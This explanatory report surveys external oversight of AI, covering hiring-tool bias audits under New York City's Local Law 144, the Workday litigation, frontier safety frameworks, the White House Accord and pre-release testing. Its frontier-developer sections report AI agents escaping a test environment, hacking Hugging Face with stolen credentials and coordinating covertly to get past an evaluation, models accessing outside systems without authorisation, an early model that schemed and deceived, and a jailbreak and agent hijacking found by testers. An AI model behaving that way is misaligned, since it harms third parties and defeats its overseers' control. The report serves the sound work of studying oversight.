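# External Oversight of AI: Review, Audits, Sector Standards, Procurement and Enforceable Limits

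## What outside control of an AI system consists of

External oversight of artificial intelligence is how people outside an AI developer check and limit what its systems do. Reviewers, auditors, standards bodies, regulators, purchasers, courts and the general public all have a role, but their powers differ greatly. Some of this oversight concerns frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Far more of it concerns deployers, the organisations that use an AI system whether or not they built it, such as hospitals, banks, employers and welfare offices. The central problem is establishing whether a rule changes how any system behaves, which is much harder than writing the rule.

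### The parties around one hiring tool

Suppose a retail chain gets forty thousand job applications a year and buys software to sort them. The software vendor pays a frontier developer for access to a language model and adds a résumé parser, a ranking algorithm and a settings page where the retailer picks a cut-off score. An applicant applies after midnight and is rejected within the hour. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday, alleges that he was rejected this quickly after applying at 12:55 a.m., as the US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024).

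Products assembled this way are common. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, report more than 250 commercial AI tools for human resources, many of which combine parts from several firms. They list what each party can do and the limits of its power. Their list omits the model developer, which belongs at the top.

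| Party | What it controls | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The design and training of the base model | Any direct part in the hiring decision |
| Vendor | The parser, the ranking method, the options on offer | A view of how each employer uses the tool |
| Deployer (the retailer) | The choice of vendor, the settings, the cut-off | Access to the vendor's algorithms, and often the skill to judge them |
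| Affected person (the applicant) | Complaints, challenges, sometimes an opt-out | The scores and the filtering criteria |
| Regulator | Rules and their enforcement | Technical depth, and reach across borders |
| Auditor | An independent evaluation | Full access to proprietary systems and training data |

Knowledge of what might go wrong tends to stay within the firm where it arose. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes this mostly to commercial confidentiality, but adds that a firm may not know it has created a risk, or that the risk may appear only when several firms' products are used together. Suppose the parser records gaps in employment accurately, the ranking algorithm marks a gap down by a few points, and the retailer interviews only the top tenth of applicants. Each choice looks defensible alone, but together they can shut out people who took a year off for cancer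 treatment, a result no firm chose. One plaintiff in the Workday case makes a roughly similar claim. According to the trade publication HR Dive, she links her rejections to screening on medical leave and on patterns of treatment and recovery.

Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and argue that even with full cooperation, no single party could see enough to audit the whole assembly. That is probably an overstatement, since parties that cooperated fully could pool their records, though they seldom have a reason to.

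### First-, second- and third-party checks

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary that two international standards organisations publish jointly, classifies checks by the checker's stake in the product. A check is first-party when the product's provider carries it out, second-party when someone with a user's interest does, and third-party when the checker is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A vendor that tests its own ranking algorithm makes a first-party check. A retailer that runs last year's applications through the tool before signing makes a second-party check, and a laboratory that answers to neither company makes a third-party one. The vocabulary also counts a consultant's check as first-party if the vendor controls the consultant's work.

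Writers on AI define audit labels differently, so "third-party audit" in a company's announcement can mean different things. In 2018 Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives this as an example of a third-party audit. Under the definitions in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) it would be second-party, because a third party there has no contract with the developer. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) would class it as internal, because it uses that term for any auditor under contract to the organization being audited. In the plainest sense, a third party is a checker who neither made nor bought the system, but this definition doesn't specify who chose the checker, who paid, or whether the company could withhold the report.

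Regulators do not fit neatly into this scheme. ISO/IEC list them among second-party checkers, as representatives of users' interests, while *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards agency NIST, puts government in a fourth category. Journalists and academics who test a product uninvited are also hard to classify. Raji and colleagues note that this testing is not conventionally called auditing, but Birhane and colleagues do call it auditing. An audit is an examination by an independent party against stated criteria, ending in a reported finding. External review is a broader term for any examination of a system or its developer by outsiders, with or without a fixed standard.

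### Accountability as a relation

A check alone does not oblige anyone to act. The obligation comes from accountability, which Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined more narrowly than the common use of the word for almost any kind of good conduct. Writers on AI still use his definition. It describes a relationship between an actor and a forum that is entitled to an account, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor "may face consequences".

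Bovens uses "may" deliberately, because the possibility of a consequence, even if the forum never acts on it, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman who cannot fine anyone can still obtain redress, and because bad publicity can hurt. The forum also does not have to impose the consequence itself. An audit office may expose waste and leave it to parliament to press the minister.

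Transparency alone does not meet this definition. A vendor that posts a page about its fairness testing has disclosed information, but no specific person or body can question the vendor about it or judge the answer.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) applied the definition to existing arrangements. Rost rated accountability "strong" for American regulation of AI medical devices because manufacturers must report, advisory committees and Congress can ask questions, and the Food and Drug Administration can withdraw a product's authorisation. Rost rated risk-scoring tools in criminal sentencing "strained" because trade-secret claims block access to information and no structured forum makes the developer or the jurisdiction justify an error, although several jurisdictions have restricted or dropped the tools. Rost concedes that another analyst could score borderline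 cases differently. The sentencing case is still informative because the tools are simple enough for an outsider to audit, yet no general arrangement requires anyone to audit them.

### From a rule to a changed system

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, adopts the request, discussion, judgement and sanction, and adds an update to the AI, a step that most accounts omit. Kun considers a process that ends with a fine unfinished, because the purpose is to improve future behaviour. The forum also needs a rule to judge by, so outside control requires five things: a rule, a means of observing, a finding, a consequence and a changed system.

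US federal guidelines on employee selection contain a "four-fifths" test. If one group's selection rate falls below 80% of the highest group's rate, the employer must show that the procedure is job-related and necessary. If the retailer's tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the rates are 30% and 21% and the ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70, so the retailer must make that showing. It is less clear whether the vendor must also answer for the result. Workday argued that, as a software vendor, it fell outside the federal discrimination statutes. The US District Court for the Northern District of California responded with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically black colleges, and the employers don't know it does this. Workday's counsel accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination would require the employer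 to know. The court observed that, on Workday's reading, apparently nobody would be liable. It held that a vendor can be liable as the employer's "agent" if the employer has delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting candidates.

That was a ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the court decided only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim. The case was still going in June 2026, when the same court let claims under California law proceed (Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false and that its recruiting tools "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else".

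Even a rule that applies to the right party does little unless someone can see whether the tool breaks it. The Workday plaintiffs asked for the company's bias-testing data and its customers' applicant data. A magistrate judge refused both requests in May 2026, according to Maatman and colleagues in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Attorney-client privilege protected the testing data because Workday's attorneys had curated it and used the results to give legal advice, even though a public "AI Fact Sheet" mentions that Workday tests for bias. The plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled the applicant data, although some of the outside organisations they had subpoenaed had told them to ask Workday. The judge did order Workday to produce its own workforce documents, since it uses the same tools in its own hiring. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to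 run bias tests under the direction of counsel, which may leave outsiders nothing to examine even when a company tests its tool carefully.

Even if the data do come out, the finding can depend on which stage of the process an auditor measures. If the retailer goes on to hire 30 of the men and 27 of the women, the rates are 3.0% and 2.7% and the ratio is 0.90, so the process passes the four-fifths test at the hiring stage despite failing it at the screening stage. Sharma and Molamohammadi find that the rules leave the choice of stage unclear. They also point out that parsers, models and thresholds change continually, while the rules assume a static system that an auditor can examine once a year. A finding may therefore describe a version of the tool that is no longer in use.

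Audit findings are easy to ignore. HireVue, another seller of hiring tools, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and defined the audit's scope. HireVue later said it would stop using facial analysis, but Birhane and colleagues write that this announcement came only after an advocacy group had filed a formal complaint with the Federal Trade Commission. The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that the prospect of enforcement influenced HireVue more than the audit did.

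The consequence can also fall on a party that cannot fix the fault. If an agency fines the retailer, the retailer can move the cut-off or drop the vendor, but it cannot rewrite the ranking algorithm, and the vendor can go on selling the same product to everyone else. A law that places every duty on the employer, as New York City's does, depends on employers to press vendors to fix their products.

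Outside oversight sometimes does change AI systems, and not always through a fine. Birhane and colleagues report that *Gender Shades*, an outside audit of facial recognition products, led to improvements in deployed systems. They find that academic audits get the most visible results when they name their targets publicly and the press covers them, and they credit journalists with the strongest record. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup helped bring about a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using one of its audience tools for housing advertisements. The investigations also helped end the use of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that had favoured rich, urban patients.

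### Four grades of evidence

Evidence that an oversight measure works may show, from weakest to strongest, that the measure produced documents, produced compliance, changed how a system behaves, or reduced harm. In the retailer's case, the weakest evidence is an audit report on a website. Evidence of compliance would show that the retailer carried out every duty in the rule. A change in behaviour would appear in the tool's selection rates, and a reduction in harm would mean fewer qualified people were unfairly turned down for a job. Achieving one of these results does not guarantee the next. For example, the vendor could adjust the tool until it advances as many women as men, but the retailer's managers could then reject the additional women at interview.

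Policy researchers outside AI make a related distinction. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014) describes a framework from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, that separates a regulatory policy's inputs, such as its budget, from its outputs and outcomes.

Most published evidence on AI oversight belongs to the two weaker grades, largely for practical reasons. Reports are easy to count, and an inspector can check duties against a list. To show a change in behaviour, a researcher has to test the system before and after the measure and know which version was running each time. To prove that harm fell, the researcher also needs a credible estimate of what would have happened without the measure and, in hiring, data on rejected applicants that vendors and employers each decline to supply. Regulators in other fields also risk measuring outputs,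 such as the number of businesses in a programme, instead of outcomes. According to material from the UK's Food Standards Agency, they mostly used quantitative measures, recognised that these carried this risk, and seldom mentioned setting up formal evaluations.

Academic research has not filled the gap. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and found their impact often unclear. Among studies that tested a product, model or algorithm, only 14% of abstracts contained the word "accountability". Some of these studies may have achieved more than anyone has recorded, because impact can take years to show. The journalists' successes, by contrast, may give too favorable a picture. Birhane and colleagues looked at two of the most prominent outlets, so their examples show what such investigations can achieve but not how often they succeed. Most of these successes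 are also evidence only that systems changed. For example, Facebook had to give up an advertising tool, but this does not establish that housing discrimination fell.

### The developer's own governance

Outside control takes money and time, and the case for leaving the matter to developers is serious. Their staff know the system and can test every update, while an annual auditor sees one version. Birhane and colleagues note that internal auditors can usually examine a system before release, when its faults have not yet hurt anyone, while outsiders often have to wait until the product is in use and then struggle for access. Public bodies have also missed problems. Raji and colleagues recount that, until 2019, NIST's regular test of facial recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups. A bill before Congress in 2022 proposed 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission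 because the agency lacked the capacity for such work.

The objection is that the vendor has more incentive to satisfy the retailer that pays it than to protect applicants, who are harmed by wrong rejections but aren't customers of either company. Raji and colleagues see the same pattern in policing software, whose makers put the police who buy it ahead of the neighbourhoods where officers use it. Knowledge inside a company also doesn't reliably reach the people who could act on it. Raji and colleagues report that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its product plans. They also cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

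Expertise and early access make a developer good at observing its system and reaching a finding. They help much less with imposing a consequence, because the company would have to impose it on itself, perhaps by delaying a product. Birhane and colleagues warn that internal auditors may struggle to persuade the people in charge to act on their results, and may face retaliation from their employer.

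## External review of frontier AI developers

To avoid being the only judge of its own safety, a frontier developer can invite outsiders to test a model before release, review how the company handles risk, or carry out a full audit. The company can truthfully call any of these "external review", but they differ greatly in what the outsiders see and who learns of their findings.

### Testing, review and audit

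In pre-release testing, a developer gives an evaluator a model before customers get it, and the evaluator measures what the model can do and how easily its safeguards break. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, does this work, as do the non-profit Apollo Research and government institutes in Britain and the United States. For its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, METR had several weeks with the model under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR noted that its other published reports had not required such approval.

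Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers typically grant non-public access through one-off contracts that outsiders rarely see, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

A review of safety practices examines a company's risk policies, who can stop a release, how the company monitors its models and what it did when something went wrong. Some reviewers work only from published documents, while others also see internal records. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had got out of a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. OpenAI then let METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's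 commitment to safety* (2026).

Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for a more demanding kind of review, in which the auditor verifies the company's safety and security claims and compares its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Both tasks depend on deep access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

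| | What outsiders examine | What access they get | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | One model and its safeguards | The model, often for a few weeks, sometimes with background on how it works | The developer, then the public if the contract allows |
| Review of safety practices | Policies, decisions, monitoring, incidents | Published documents, or whatever records the developer opens | The public, if the reviewers publish |
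| Full audit, as Brundage and colleagues propose it | The whole company, including models that only its staff use | Model internals, training processes, governance records, staff interviews | The board and executives in full, sometimes a regulator, and the public in summary |

The Hugging Face incident shows why the timing of a review and the reviewer's level of access matter. The agents did their damage during testing, so a check in the last weeks before release could have come too late. Some of the warning signs were in the company's emails, which an evaluator with access only to the model would not have seen. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before the hack.

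### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can both support a developer's claim that its filters block requests for help with a cyberattack, but rely on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence a reader should place in an audit's findings.

**AAL-1** relies heavily on information from the company and mainly supports conclusions about one system. The auditor would attack the filters on the version it received, and would probably take the company's word that customers get the same version. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI generally, meaning systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They also describe it as the peak of current practice.

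At **AAL-2**, the auditor gets more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. The audit also covers company-wide risks. For the filters, an auditor might read logs of past failures and interview the staff who decide when to switch a filter off. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.

At **AAL-3**, auditors make fewer assumptions and cover all relevant systems, processes and risks. They might have to establish independently that the filters run on every product, including tools that only employees use. Brundage and colleagues say this level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

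**AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company, such as strengthening the filters only on the accounts it gave the auditor or hiding an unfiltered system. AAL-4 is not feasible yet either, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and early pilots to make both upper levels possible.

A conclusion about a frontier system may start to mislead within days or weeks, even if auditors had extensive access. Brundage and colleagues propose timing checks according to how quickly their subject changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so auditors could assess them in depth at intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and automated monitoring would track the parts that change daily. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse when one of them failed. This would answer much of the complaint that annual audits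 describe software no longer in use, if developers allowed the monitoring.

The levels are a proposal, and the confidence assigned to each is a judgement, not a measured rate of faults caught. The many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions, which could all gain work if audits spread. These staff are also among those best placed to know how little access evaluators now get, so the description of present practice is probably more reliable than the forecast of what higher levels would achieve.

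### What developers have put in writing

An auditor can check whether a company keeps its promises only if those promises are specific. Since an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies that describe how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve for the non-profit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

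The assessment scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, mostly adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. Each of the 780 resulting scores is accompanied by quotations from the company's framework and the reasoning behind the score.

Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion. This weakens the excuse that stronger commitments are impractical, because at least one competitor has already made each commitment counted in that score, on paper.

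The gap was widest in governance, where the median company scored 20% and the composite of best practices scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without detail. Judging by their frameworks, an outside auditor at most of these companies would find no internal audit function to work with.

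The frameworks' vague wording is as much of a problem as their omissions. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and they leave unclear who makes the final decision. If a framework promises only to consider a pause, the company could release a model that tests show has crossed a danger threshold. A reviewer would then have to establish whether anyone had considered pausing, and a short meeting would be enough to comply. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowers its standards, the others may follow without breaking any promise.

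Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a company may do more or less than its framework says. The benchmark comes from industries with decades of experience, so low marks for a young industry are not surprising. Scoring also involves subjective judgement, although readers can use the published reasoning to dispute individual marks. The study belongs to the weakest grade of evidence about oversight because it shows only what documents exist and what they contain.

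The documents have started to matter legally, however. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The possibility of fines gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. Stelling and colleagues found cases in which revisions weakened commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification, but did not establish why.

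### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, which all have safety frameworks, did not sign.

The text runs to two pages, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its main provisions. Each company commits to four layers of control:

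- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes problems

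The reference to hacking followed disclosures by three of the signatories. Besides OpenAI's incidents, Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The Accord originally set no dates. The companies later agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

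| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

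The auditor therefore arrives up to a month before the standards are in place. That may be harmless if the auditor helps the company prepare. But an audit needs criteria, and an auditor that helps write them will later judge controls it helped shape. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Another weakness is that, under the Accord, the auditor checks only whether controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. If a company intends its filter to catch 60% of dangerous requests and it does, the auditor can report success. Brundage and colleagues would also have the auditor compare the filter with outside standards. The gap may narrow, since the Accord has the companies meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, but the companies would be setting those standards themselves.

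The four commitments also do not require anyone to publish findings. The reports go to the board committee, whose members can question executives and demand a fix. The committee is therefore an internal forum in Bovens's sense, but the public learns little unless a company chooses to disclose more.

The Accord has no penalties either. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the developers' "self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The task force can still call the companies back, and missing a public deadline would be embarrassing. Bovens counted bad publicity as a consequence, but it is a weak one for a company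 whose rivals have all missed the same deadline.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the agreement as "a start", and its text states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. But Trump opposed federal legislation, and Congress had not agreed on any. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

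Desai (2026), writing as an auditor in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the Accord but objects that it does not say who is qualified to carry out assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. A developer might hire a firm that helped design its controls, or agree a scope that excludes the major risks, and customers might still read a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system.

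Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assessments, and her remedies include minimum qualifications for assessors and, "where appropriate", accreditation. Such rules would bring business to firms like hers. But the Accord's wording, which anyone can check, supports her criticism. Other industries have long faced the separate problems of how to accredit auditors and who should pay them.

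As of early December 2026, the Accord had produced a signed text and a timetable. If the companies meet their deadlines, evidence of compliance will be available by February, but it will take longer to learn whether any model behaves differently.

### Findings that changed a model

Governments have built their own testing institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. Both test models by agreement with developers. A June 2026 executive order set up a 30-day window in which developers can give US national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. The arrangement is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for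 Frontier Models* (2026).

Testers who cannot block a release can still get flaws fixed. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI itself. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

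The British institute had meanwhile been attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining the classifiers that screen requests. Anthropic reported that month that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. It said it had restructured its safeguards instead of just fixing that vulnerability.

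These cases reach the third grade of evidence, a change in how a system behaves. The link from finding to fix is unusually clear in the ChatGPT Agent case, because OpenAI acted on a specific flaw within a day. However, the accounts come from the developers, who have more reason to publicise a successful collaboration than a report they ignored. The accounts also do not show how much harm the fixes prevented, since nobody knows whether a criminal would have found the same flaws.

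It is harder to tell whether outsiders can affect a release. In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in its safety report and released a later version of the model. Apollo's finding may have prompted the correction, but Anthropic said its own tests had found much the same problem, an excessive willingness to follow harmful instructions, so it might well have made the correction anyway. Part of Apollo's contribution was to put a warning from outside the company on record.

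A company gives up little by making a fix that takes a day. None of these findings led a company to abandon a product, which would be a much better test of whether outside review can outweigh commercial interest.

Before METR reviewed the Hugging Face incident, one or two agents were believed to have attacked the company. METR found that roughly 700 had done so over six days in July, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were trying to work out how to get past a common hacking evaluation. OpenAI released its own report alongside METR's.

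This is strong evidence that outsiders with access to internal records can correct the public account of an incident, but weaker evidence that they changed OpenAI's systems. On 12 September, about two weeks after the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving third-party evaluators more access. NPR describes this as a response to safety concerns in general, so METR's report may have been one cause among several. METR called its investigation "brief".

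METR wants investigations like this to be routine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, after the Hugging Face hack, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. METR had recently documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies. For now, developers can largely choose which incidents outsiders investigate.

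### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside investigators also depend on a developer's staff, who know which records exist and what they mean. METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. OpenAI fired Korbak around the start of October 2026, along with Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

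OpenAI says an investigation found that all three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader said the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI has not made the specific violations public.

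The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, but never in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He says he was given no details of what he had said or when, and that "Talking to METR was my job" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. The researchers' joint letter adds that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

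Wang's case may not concern reviewers. She says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting work, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove that access.

METR declined to comment to NPR. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from the statements so far, and the two accounts of Korbak's dismissal are partly compatible. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while giving a reviewer the information it needs. Suppose METR asks how the company noticed the rogue agents, and a full answer requires describing a secret monitoring method. If the company has not set out in advance what employees may tell a reviewer, an engineer who regards that answer as cooperation and a manager who regards it as a leak could both be sincere.

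OpenAI's best argument is that outside access works only if confidentiality holds. A developer that cannot trust its staff to respect limits will open fewer records to the next investigator, and no company could let each employee decide which secrets to share. But employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs without a published reason may now avoid frank conversations with evaluators, even if the dismissals were justified. The researchers warn of this chilling effect in their letter, and say that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving external auditors "much more limited access and scope".

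OpenAI says it agrees with the researchers' recommendations and remains committed to third-party evaluation. A written list of what staff may tell a reviewer, agreed before the work begins, would make that commitment more credible and protect the company's secrets. The Accord's four commitments do not include such a list, so each company will settle with its new auditor how freely employees may talk.

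## Compulsory audits: New York City's law on hiring tools

Frontier developers mostly decide for themselves whether outsiders may examine their models. In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its law covers software that employers use for hiring and promotion, and it has been in force long enough for academics and state auditors to check its results.

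### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

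The law therefore covers a retailer that rejects everyone below a cut-off score, but not a competitor that buys the same software and tells its recruiters to weigh the score no more heavily than work experience.

An employer covered by the law must post a summary of its latest audit and the date it began using the tool on the jobs section of its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, though a general notice on the website is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The auditor cannot have any role in making or using the tool, or any financial stake in the employer or vendor, but the employer or vendor still picks the auditor. A first violation carries a fine of up to $500, and later ones carry fines of $500 to $1,500. Each day of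 unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The law sets no pass mark for the audit. The auditor calculates how different groups fare and the employer publishes the figures, but the law doesn't require anyone to change the tool or stop using it, however bad the figures are. In one worked example in the city's rules, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". Asian women score in the upper half at a third of the rate of the top-scoring groups, and the rules present this simply as a properly completed audit. Other laws against discrimination still apply to that employer, but other agencies enforce them.

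### The impact ratio

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which compares selection rates in the same way as the federal four-fifths test. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, which is the four-fifths threshold. Federal agencies use that threshold as a rule of thumb for spotting what they call adverse impact, not as the legal definition of discrimination. Auditors in New York calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two.

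Many tools score applicants without selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, though employers rarely use the median as their cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0, which indicates parity. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 5% ÷ 15% = 0.33.

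Applicants often don't state their sex or race, and auditors may leave them out of the calculation as long as they report how many there were. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how far these gaps could move a ratio. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and there are *x* applicants whose group is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

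*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

Both figures assume that all the applicants in the unknown category belong to the group. The lower figure assumes they were all rejected, and the upper one that they all advanced. If the example also included 50 applicants of unknown sex, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40/150 to 90/150, or 0.27 to 0.60. Dividing by the men's rate, which the method holds at 0.5, gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2. A published ratio of 0.8 could therefore be consistent with either a serious disadvantage for women or a modest advantage.

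The assumption is deliberately extreme. A milder one is that the unknown applicants split between the groups in the same proportion as the known ones, so 25 of the 50 are women. The ratio then lies between 0.64 and 1.04, which still doesn't show whether the tool meets the four-fifths threshold.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues tried to find every audit posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, where one audit means the results for one tool and one job position. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit that they could find. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, but much of that software may fall outside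 the law, so the difference doesn't show how many audits are missing.

Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. A full audit in the city's format has 23 ratios, some for very small groups, and one low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%, so the figure doesn't show that half the tools discriminate. Still, all the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

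Missing data make even the good ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Where audits gave the number of unknown applicants, Gerchick and colleagues applied their bounds and found that 70% of ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. The 70% figure shows how little the audits establish. It is not an estimate of discrimination, since nobody supposes that all the unknown applicants belong to one group, but the 28% figure is harder to dismiss because its assumption is less extreme.

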